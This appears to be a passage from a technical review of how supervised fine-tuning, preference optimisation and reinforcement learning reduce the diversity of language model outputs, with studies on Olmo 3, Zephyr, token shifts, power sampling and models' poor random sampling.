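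*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested two other model families on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The score was the number of groups, so a model that never repeated itself would score 10.

| Models | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
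|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Embedding distance, % of base | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Embedding distance, % of base | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Embedding distance, % of base | 100 | no SFT | no DPO | 93 |
| Zephyr | Groups among 10 answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | none |
| Tulu 3 | Groups among 10 answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | not measured | 9.31 |

Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety at SFT, which used 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models. In the table, the Instruct branch seems to have lost less at SFT and more at DPO, but its SFT started from the Think SFT model, not the base model. This further SFT, on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, and DPO then removed most of that gain.

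This is good evidence that the effect of SFT depends on the examples. It is weaker evidence that uniform examples caused the Think model's loss of variety, because the two branches also differ in their starting points, formats and preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues describe the link with the data as a co-variation and leave direct tests of the data to future work.

The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that Think models give similar answers because they write out their reasoning first. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an empty block, accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school mathematics and by 32% on harder geometry problems, but the final answers remained about as similar to one another as before. The main exception was story writing, where variety increased slightly.

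Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause of collapse in Zephyr. The share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. There were 200 questions, so the count rose from three after SFT to eight after DPO. The average number of groups, which uses all the questions, fell by about 0.6 at each stage. DPO did have a larger effect than SFT on next-token entropy, which averaged 1.175 nats in the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO.

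In Tulu 3, SFT slightly reduced the number of groups, and the later stages, DPO and RLVR, reversed most of that drop. The final model did not differ significantly from the base model. Together, DPO and RLVR therefore need not reduce variety, at least on this measure. Liu had no checkpoint between the two stages and could not separate their effects.

### Why researchers blame different stages

The choice of task is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. On TruthfulQA, one of Karouzos and colleagues' 15 tasks, the Think model lost 79% of the base model's embedding distance, while Zephyr lost only 14% of its groups on questions from the same benchmark. However, the two measures are sensitive to different things. Ten answers that make the same point in different words form several groups under Liu's method, but their embeddings lie close together.

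In Karouzos and colleagues' data on story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between the meanings of its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied.

Liu's main result depends heavily on how he measures similarity between answers. For Qwen3-14B, a tuned model, all ten answers fell into a single group on 40% of the benchmark's 790 questions when he compared characters, and on 79% when he compared embeddings. On the first 200 questions, comparing characters gave 28.5% for the tuned model and 1.0% for its base model. Three models that test whether one answer logically implies another gave only 6% to 9% for the tuned model.

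The share of questions whose answers all fell into one group also depends on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, it fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit on answers from 40 tokens to 200. The abstract gives 33.5% for 200-token answers on 200 questions, so the figure for longer answers is uncertain. The grouping results are also inconsistent. Liu merges answers whose similarity is at least some threshold, so a higher threshold should leave fewer questions with a single group, but the reported share rises from 28% at a threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5. The contrast between Qwen3's base and tuned models is too large to be explained by these problems, but the absolute rates are not reliable.

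A developer may also want uniform answers. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, Qwen3 answered ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body. The base model's varied answers to such questions probably include errors, and removing those errors reduces variety even if the relative probabilities of the good answers stay the same.

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate these effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among the correct responses alone. On the mathematics tasks, 57% to 64% of the decline in variety remained. The figure was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another. Tuning therefore both removed errors and narrowed the range of correct responses, in proportions that varied greatly between tasks.

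Correct responses became less varied, so tuning cannot have simply preserved the odds between them, but this does not show which responses remained. A model could have converged on the base model's most likely solution or on one that it learned from its teachers. Neither study tracked the odds between particular acceptable answers from one stage to the next, so the studies show where variety was lost but not whether the model was imitating the reference.

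### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

The theory predicts that long enough training on correctness without a KL penalty will concentrate a model on a few answers. The RL-Zero models were trained without the penalty and kept 93% of the base model's variety. They also changed little otherwise. On grade-school mathematics, they answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. They may have kept their variety because training had not changed them much.

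The type of reward seems to have mattered. The version trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and the one trained on code that must pass tests kept 88%. RLVR reduced the Instruct model's variety in mathematics much more, by 37% of the base model's level in one stage. In the Think model, it slightly increased variety on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had so little variety left that training could only broaden it. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

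The loss of variety reduced the benefit of voting among several answers. On grade-school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. Much of this difference is due to the Think model's high starting accuracy. But on algebra problems, where an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49% before voting, the RL-Zero model gained 15 points and the Think model gained 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied.

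### Fine-tuning that restores variety

SFT trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so it should increase variety when the examples are more varied than the model's own answers. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the rate among people. The model is too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

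The first test used three large opinion surveys. The prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 or more human answers, every model was within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Small amounts of data sometimes moved a model further from the human rate. Qwen3.5-2B, which had started closest to it, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

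The second test used human-written solutions to coding problems and compared the programs' structure. Before SFT, the two Qwen models were more varied than the human level and the two Gemma models less varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 is the human level. SFT on the human programs moved all four models' ratios towards 1.

Part of the explanation is statistical. Suppose that people split evenly between two answers, and that a model trained on a small sample learns either a 60–40 split or a 40–60 split, with equal chance. The average over many training runs is exactly right, but two answers from any one model match 52% of the time, compared with 50% for people. Noise in training therefore makes models too uniform. A model that starts out too varied pulls in the other direction until it has seen enough data. Writing $p$ for the human distribution, $q$ for the trained model's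 and $b$ for the average error $\mathbb{E}[q]-p$, the expected difference in matching rates is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y q(y)^2\Big] - \sum_y p(y)^2 = \sum_y \mathrm{Var}\big(q(y)\big) + \sum_y b(y)^2 + 2\sum_y p(y)\,b(y).$$

Only the last term can be negative. The researchers checked the formula by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known true probabilities, and found differences of both signs. They also prove that the two matching rates can differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$, so a model that reproduces its examples well enough must also reproduce their variety. The bound is useful for a survey answer but will often be uninformative for long responses, since the rates cannot differ by more than 1 and the divergence between two models' essays can easily exceed 1 nat.

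A model can have a matching rate near the human one without giving human answers, because a 70–30 split and a 30–70 split have the same rate. The experiments also differ from ordinary instruction tuning because their examples were sampled from the population that the model was supposed to imitate. Developers' usual examples come from a few models or a small group of writers, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would be just as uniform as they are. Together with the recovery in Olmo 3 Instruct, these results suggest that SFT does not inherently reduce variety, but does so when the examples are narrow or few.

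### Collapse onto a token the base model did not favour

The squeezing effect predicts that pushing down rejected responses makes the model's most likely tokens even more likely. Li and colleagues found a collapse in the opposite direction. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses to driving situations by how severe the consequences would be. Their loss compared the average log-probability per token of each response and used no reference model.

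On unseen lists, the trained model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time. But almost all the text it generated collapsed into repetitions of "textt", a rare token that the base model had ranked extremely low. This token had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost. The same kind of collapse appeared in 14 of the 17 base models tested, in some cases only after six times as much training. Two of the 14 cycled through the forms of one word, such as "crash", instead of repeating a single token. The tokens that came to dominate had typically started 17 to 39 nats below the base model's most likely tokens.

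The cause lies in parameters that all contexts share, which the single-softmax analysis of squeezing leaves out. At each position, a language model computes a vector, the final hidden state, and uses it to score every possible next token. Li and colleagues compared these vectors before and after training. Most of the change was a shift in the same direction at every position, for both preferred and rejected responses. They call this shift the *common-mode offset*.

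A ranking loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so it does little to prevent a shift that lowers both. In four collapsed models, the shift lowered both responses' scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3. It also raised the score of one token everywhere. Once this increase exceeded the base model's preference for its top token, the unwanted token could become the most likely one instead.

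Interventions support this account. Adding the offset to the hidden states of an untrained copy made it repeat the same token, while random shifts of the same size did not. Removing half of the offset's effect on the collapsed Llama model's token scores reduced degenerate outputs on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%.

Whether collapse occurs depends on how long the loss keeps widening the margin between preferred and rejected responses. The researchers estimate the margin at which the gradient falls to about 1% of its initial strength. For standard DPO at β = 0.1, this is 50 nats for the whole response, the same margin at which Chen and colleagues' theorem requires a loss of 0.007. For a typical response of 182 tokens, that is 0.3 nats per token. A loss that averages over tokens can require a far larger margin. The table compares three losses on Llama-2-7B with UltraFeedback pairs. The offset's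 relative strength is its gain for the token closest to overtaking the base model's top token, divided by the base model's preference for that top token.

| Loss | Margin per token at which pushing nearly stops (nats) | Offset's relative strength, usual training | Offset's relative strength, three times as long | Degenerate outputs, three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 1.91 | 4.53 | 99% |
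| SimPO, training all parameters | 2.4 | 0.33 | 1.29 | 80% |
| Standard DPO | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages over tokens and has no reference model. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse, so the reference model does not explain why standard DPO avoids it. DPO avoids collapse here because it soon stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, which is also why it corrects so few rankings.

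The text could also deteriorate without collapsing. After the usual amount of training from the base model, SimPO produced strings of unrelated words, with the lost probability scattered across the vocabulary. This made the model more varied but much less useful. When the researchers started SimPO from a public SFT model with its authors' settings, no single token came to dominate, though the outputs still got worse with three times as much training.

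Li and colleagues also tested a correction. They subtract the offset when they calculate the loss on rejected responses, so that enlarging it no longer lowers those responses' scores. They then add one or both of two penalties,

$$\lambda_{\text{norm}}\,\|\bar b\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\text{loud}}\;\kappa \log \sum_v \exp\!\left(\frac{(W\bar b)_v}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\bar b$ is the offset, $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and κ sets how closely the second expression approximates a maximum. The first penalty keeps the offset small, and the second discourages it from raising any one token's score by a large amount.

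With this correction, none of four base models collapsed at training lengths that had caused collapse without it. At most about 12% of their outputs were degenerate, and they still ranked 94% to 96% of unseen pairs correctly. Three existing remedies that support the probability of the preferred response left 71% to 81% of the lost probability on one rare token. On UltraFeedback, however, the corrected model won 65% of comparisons with its base model, about the same as 64% for the simplest of those remedies. The protection also weakened with longer training, and at six times the usual length an OLMo model still developed a dominant token, this time through changes specific to each position, which the two penalties do not cover.

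## Comparing tuned models with the models they came from

A direct way to test for imitation is to give a tuned model and its base model the same text and compare their next-token predictions. The predictions usually agree closely, but this is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because small differences at individual tokens compound over a response.

### Agreement token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts*, had a tuned model such as Llama-2-chat answer questions using greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They call a position unshifted if that token was the base model's first choice, marginal if it was the second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

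The full paper, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), reports that 77.7% of positions were unshifted for Llama 2, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and were more common early in an answer. Tokens carrying factual knowledge were mostly unshifted.

Any two competent models would have the same top token at many positions, because most tokens are easy to predict. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and tuned models such as the OLMo pair, and found that the base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but that these included more than 80% of the shifted positions. Tuning therefore mostly changed predictions that were already uncertain in the base model.

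Tuning can also make the reference model's top token much more likely without changing which token ranks first. A position counts as unshifted even if tuning raises that token's probability from 0.4 to 0.99.

### How small differences compound

If two models' top tokens differ at 5% of positions, and each position is independent of the others, their greedy answers match for 100 tokens with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. At Llama 2's match rate of 77.7%, the probability is about one in 90 billion.

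Real shifts cluster near the start of a response rather than occurring independently, so two models may agree for a long time once they share an opening. But the opening often determines what kind of response follows, and the measurement doesn't capture this because the base model always continues the tuned model's text instead of its own. If a tuned model begins by answering a question where the base model would have listed more questions, the comparison records a few shifted tokens and then compares the models on an answer the base model would not have started.

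The token comparisons therefore support the claim that, given the opening of a tuned model's response, the base model would usually continue in much the same way. They do not show that the base model's own greedy output resembles the tuned model's.

### Which tokens RLVR changes

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares the whole next-token distributions of the base model Qwen2.5-32B with those of two versions trained with RLVR. One version used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and leaves more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO under tighter constraints. The paper measures the differences with Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69.

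In the trained models' own solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. It was highest near the start of a solution and rose slightly again at the end.

This measure can miss sharpening. The main results count only the tokens that make up the top 70% of each model's probability, so a token above 0.7 counts as certain. If a token's probability rises from 0.75 to 0.999, the measured divergence is zero. With the full distributions and only one alternative token, the divergence is still only about 0.09, just below the 0.1 that the team treats as high. Yet over ten such positions, the chance of taking the top token every time rises from 6% to 99%. The team repeated the measurement with full distributions and still found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions,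 so sharpening on this scale cannot be widespread. Sharpening at the remaining positions could still narrow a response considerably.

Where divergence was high, the trained model's top token matched the base model's only about 30% of the time, so RLVR did more there than sharpen the token probabilities. But more than 80% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions, and more than 90% of SimpleRL's, were among the base model's top three. Only about 5% of DAPO's, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a probability below 0.01 under the base model.

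### Swapping tokens between models

The team then tested how much the few changed tokens matter. In one experiment, the base model wrote the solution, but the trained model chose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. A second experiment reversed the roles. The table shows the average number of tokens per response that had to change to roughly match the other model's accuracy.

| Test and method | Trained model's tokens in base model's text | Accuracy | Base model's tokens in trained model's text | Accuracy |
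|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 26% to about 8% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 45% to about 8% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 13% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

The small number of swaps needed is more informative than the fact that swapping works, because a mixture that follows the trained model wherever the two models disagree must behave much like the trained model. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader, but they led to different solutions. Two models can therefore agree on about 95% of tokens while one is three times as accurate as the other, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that their complete responses are similar.

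SFT changed the same base model much more broadly. After SFT on 42,000 solutions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the divergence was high at many more positions. The tuned model also more often chose tokens that the base model had ranked outside its top three or given a very low probability. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data and training steps, SFT changed the weights about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning in the 32-billion-parameter model and 7 times as much in a smaller one.

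This contrast makes sense because RLVR reinforces the model's own samples, while SFT trains the model to copy examples written by others. It also fits the large loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found at the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think. A model that narrows during SFT may be imitating whoever wrote its examples rather than its base model.

### Branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured each model on its own samples, which avoids the problem of shared text. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of choices per token:

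$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a whole response in nats and $N$ is its length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2.

The tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 typically had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models. At the start of a response, the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

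Even a low branching factor leaves many possible strings. A model with a branching factor of 1.2 over 100 tokens has the same entropy as an even choice among about 83 million responses, although these could all be paraphrases of one answer. Some of the concentration is not caused by tuning. The branching factor usually fell over the course of a response in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the text a model had generated so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again.

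The measurements also add to the disagreement over which training stage reduces variety. On story writing, SFT lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model by 42%, and DPO lowered it by 21%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 15% from SFT and 26% from DPO. In another group of models, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, then reduced it to about 2.17.

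Yang and colleagues suspected that tuning mainly steers a model towards openings that even the base model would continue predictably. To test this, they had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers, but let the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of the supplied words came early in the answers, and the base model's branching factor fell after them.

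The result supports the idea that the base model could already produce the tuned model's narrow range of responses, but it doesn't show that the base model favoured them. For example, a tuned model might begin 90% of its answers with an opening that its base model used in only 1%.

### Sharpening a base model without training

If tuning only sharpened the base model, one could get the same behaviour by sharpening the base model directly, with no training. The natural way to do this for whole responses is to sample from the power distribution,

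$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

where $p$ is the base model. As *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* shows, this is also the best policy under the KL-penalised objective when the reward is the base model's own log-probability and α = 1 + 1/β. It is the limiting case of typicality bias, with raters who care about nothing else.

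Sharpening and rewarding correctness have quite different effects on the earlier example, in which A, B and C are correct and D is wrong.

| | A | B | C | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.25 |
| Best policy for a correctness reward, β = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |

Sharpening nearly eliminates two correct answers and keeps the common wrong one. It improves accuracy here only because the most likely answer is correct. The same paper proves more generally that, as α rises, the average reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and log-probability under the power distribution. Sharpening therefore helps on questions where more likely responses tend to be better and hurts where they tend to be worse.

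Lowering the temperature also sharpens a model, but only one token at a time. In the example of Californian cities, a temperature of 1/2, which squares each token's probability before rescaling, raises the chance of starting with "San" from 60% to 69%. Under the power distribution with α = 2, that chance falls to 46%, because "San" splits its probability among three cities.

The paper gives an exact formula for this difference. To get the odds of token $a$ over token $b$ under the power distribution, one multiplies their low-temperature odds by

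$$\exp\!\big((1-\alpha)\,[H_\alpha(a) - H_\alpha(b)]\big),$$

where $H_\alpha(a)$ is the Rényi entropy, a variant of ordinary entropy, of everything that could follow $a$. For "San" and "Los" these entropies are 1.06 and 0.10, so the low-temperature odds of 2.25 shrink to 0.86. No adjustment to the current token alone can reproduce this, because the correction depends on the rest of the response.

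### Karan and Du's sampler

Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The algorithm starts with a draft $y$, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything from there on. The new draft $y'$ replaces the old one with probability

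$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right),$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. Otherwise the old draft stays. After enough rounds, the drafts follow the power distribution.

In Karan and Du's algorithm, the base model generates proposals at a temperature of 1/α, and the algorithm then accepts or rejects each one, a correction that low-temperature sampling alone lacks. With α = 2 in the city example, it would always accept a change from a "San" city to a "Los" city but would accept the reverse only 38% of the time.

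For long answers, they extend the draft 192 tokens at a time and run up to ten rounds of rewriting after each extension. On mathematics problems, this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared this method, at α = 4, with models trained by GRPO on the training problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a test set from the same collection, and on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

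| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
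| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

With the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the GRPO training did not cover. Low temperature alone accounted for 77% and 63% of power sampling's gains on MATH500. The Phi comparison is less informative because GRPO barely helped that model in mathematics and made it worse at programming, and because Phi-3.5-mini-instruct was already a tuned model.

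Karan and Du also scored the MATH500 answers under Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that GRPO training started from. The GRPO model's answers clustered at the highest average log-probability per token, and power sampling's answers scored nearly as high but varied more. This is direct evidence that RLVR moved the model towards text that was already likely under the starting model. It does not show that the model moved towards the most likely whole responses, because GRPO answers averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 before training, and longer responses usually have lower total probability.

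### Does power sampling reach its target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers do not reach the power distribution. When they ran the Metropolis-Hastings sampler for 400 steps, higher values of α made it behave like a hill climber, which accepts a rewrite if it is more likely than the current draft and then gets stuck. They found a similar failure in Power-SMC, a faster sampler that develops many drafts in parallel and copies the ones with the highest weights. Within 64 tokens of each copying step, 64 drafts had shrunk to the equivalent of about eight.

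They then compared Power-SMC with two simpler methods on MATH500. One generates several complete answers at low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The other writes 16 drafts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, replaces them with copies of the four most likely drafts. Finally, they trained models directly towards the power distribution with α = 4.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
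|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Most likely complete answer, per token | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Most likely drafts, every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Training towards the power distribution | failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Copying the most likely drafts recovered almost all of Power-SMC's gain, so the benefit seems to come from selecting likely text rather than from sampling the power distribution accurately. The table does not include Karan and Du's sampler, but *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* tested it on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was 71.4% with power sampling and 68.3% with low-temperature sampling. Running low-temperature sampling four times and keeping the answer with the highest average log-probability per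 token raised accuracy to 75.6% and used fewer tokens than power sampling.

The failed training run is the most revealing result about what tuned models imitate. As Qwen2.5-7B got closer to the power distribution, which is the base model's distribution over whole responses raised to a high power, its answers collapsed into very short ones. Similarly, some of the exact modes that Yoshida found were empty. Tuned models do not usually behave like this, so they are not imitating the power distribution. The evidence fits much better with their imitating answers that have a high likelihood per token among those of ordinary length.

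### Does RLVR add anything new?

These experiments are relevant to a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model new solutions or only makes it produce existing ones more often. In one sense the second view is true by definition, because the best policy under a KL penalty only reweights the reference model's responses. But a response that the reference model would produce once in a trillion samples is new for practical purposes.

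The token-swapping results do not settle which kind of reweighting took place. At most of the positions that changed, the trained model's token was plausible under the base model, but a response made up of plausible tokens can still be extremely improbable as a whole. If the base model had an independent 50% chance of choosing each of SimpleRL's 38 swapped tokens, it would choose all of them about once in 275 billion responses. A correct solution may not need all of those tokens, however, and the base model solved 8% of the problems without help.

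Researchers usually compare the two models with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.5 and a harder one with probability 0.05, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0.005. With one attempt per problem, average accuracy rises from 28% to 48%. With 100 attempts, it falls from nearly 100% to 70%, because the trained model usually fails to solve the harder problem. A trained model that scores higher than its base model at small $k$ but lower at large $k$ has therefore concentrated on some solutions at the expense of others.

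*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* summarises the main findings on each side. Yue and colleagues (2025) often found this crossover in models trained with RLVR. He and colleagues (2025) traced it to GRPO's bias towards reinforcing responses that are already likely, which agrees with the earlier analysis of a policy-gradient step. Liu and colleagues (2025), however, reported that models trained with much longer reinforcement learning can beat the base model even when both get many attempts.

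In Karan and Du's experiments, the GRPO model's pass@k levelled off while power sampling's kept rising until it reached the base model's, and they conclude that power sampling avoids the loss of diversity. However, accurate samples from the power distribution at α = 4 should be much less varied than the base model's, since raising probabilities to the fourth power turns odds of 5 to 1 into 625 to 1. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the power distribution, its pass@k fell as α increased. The variety in Karan and Du's samples may therefore come from separate runs getting stuck on different answers. But at α = 1.5, the trained model's pass@k at large $k$ was higher than before training, so mild sharpening can make rare correct solutions easier to find.

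Talwar and colleagues also cite evidence that mathematical reasoning can improve even when the training reward is barely or even negatively correlated with correctness. A model can hardly learn mathematics from such a reward, so sharpening is a plausible explanation for the gains.

Pass@k can overstate both a base model's abilities and what training adds to them. With hundreds of attempts, a base model can reach a correct final answer by luck or faulty reasoning. A trained model that scores higher at large $k$ may only have made very rare solutions common enough to appear. The evidence favours reweighting as the main effect of ordinary RLVR runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it is much less informative about long training runs. In the Qwen team's comparisons, DAPO improved accuracy more than SimpleRL and also promoted unlikely tokens more often. The team suggests that these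 rare promotions may matter for reasoning.

### Quality control and merged answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that models seem to lose variety after tuning mostly because tuning filters out poor content and merges several answers into one. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, many of them from online forums.

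By the usual measure, the chat model's answers were much less varied. The average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. But its answers were also 11 times as long on the first set and nearly four times as long on the second.

To find out what had disappeared, the researchers had GPT-4 judge whether a chat answer covered the information in five base-model answers to the same open-ended question. GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base-model answer was. The chat answer usually included the content of the helpful answers, and the answers with information it left out tended to be unhelpful.

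On the controversial questions, most of the base model's answers argued for either yes or no. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently across samples. Lake and colleagues call this a move from *distributional pluralism*, in which different samples express different views, to *Overton pluralism*, in which one response covers the range of reasonable views.

This is an important correction to studies that count any fall in variety as a loss. It also complicates the idea of imitation. The chat model's information was available in the base model, but its typical answer was a balanced one that the base model gave relatively rarely. In terms of stance, the chat model settled on something that the base model did not favour. (The comparison skips the SFT model, which may already have favoured balanced answers.)

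Lake and colleagues also tested whether the base model could produce the chat model's answers without tuning. They gave it example answers from the chat model and a summary of the answer it was supposed to match. On the open-ended questions, the closest of its five attempts had a vocabulary overlap of 0.33 with the chat answer, almost the same as the 0.34 between two chat answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

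This shows that a base model can write such answers when the prompt guides it toward them, but not that it would do so without the summary, which revealed much of the content. The comparison is also generous because it sets the best of five attempts against an average.

The claim about lost variety also has limits. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which had already removed some of the base model's rarer answers, and they tested only one pair of models for missing information. Quality control does not fully explain the loss, since Karouzos and colleagues found less variety even among correct answers. Merging acceptable answers into one response cannot help when someone asks for one random number or one story, because the response has room for only one.

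## What released models do when many answers are acceptable

Released models often give the same answer almost every time, even when the prompt asks them to vary it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o seven prompts that each stated how often every option should come up, and ran each prompt 200 times at temperature 1. On every prompt, a single option made up more than 94% of the answers. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model always answered A. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it always answered B, so the prompt determined which option came up but not how often.

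GPT-4o also favoured certain answers when asked for a random choice. It picked 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of answers.

Newer models have the same problem, but its severity varies widely between models and can depend on the language of the task. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose at random among equivalent options, with reasoning switched off. They scored each model by the entropy of its choices as a share of the maximum, so 1 means the choices were perfectly even and 0 means the model always made the same choice. On English text tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT 5.1 scored 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. Kimi's score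 fell to 0.18 in Chinese.

### Why a higher temperature does not help

Temperature divides the gaps between the model's logits. Jang and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4o's top two options ranged from 3.75 nats to more than 16, depending on the target. At temperature 1, a gap of 14 nats means odds of about 1.2 million to 1 in favor of the top option. At temperature 2, the highest the API allows, that gap shrinks to 7 nats, and the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. Even the smallest gap they found leaves odds of 6.5 to 1 at temperature 2.

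Turning a 14-nat gap into a 70–30 split requires shrinking it to ln(7/3), or 0.85 nats, which takes a temperature of about 16.5. But a higher temperature also raises the weight of every other token relative to the top option. Suppose that 100,000 irrelevant, almost impossible tokens each start 30 nats below the top option. At 16.5, each would have 16% of the top option's weight, and together they would outweigh it 16,000 to 1. As the temperature rose, the model would start producing mostly noise long before it reached the requested split.

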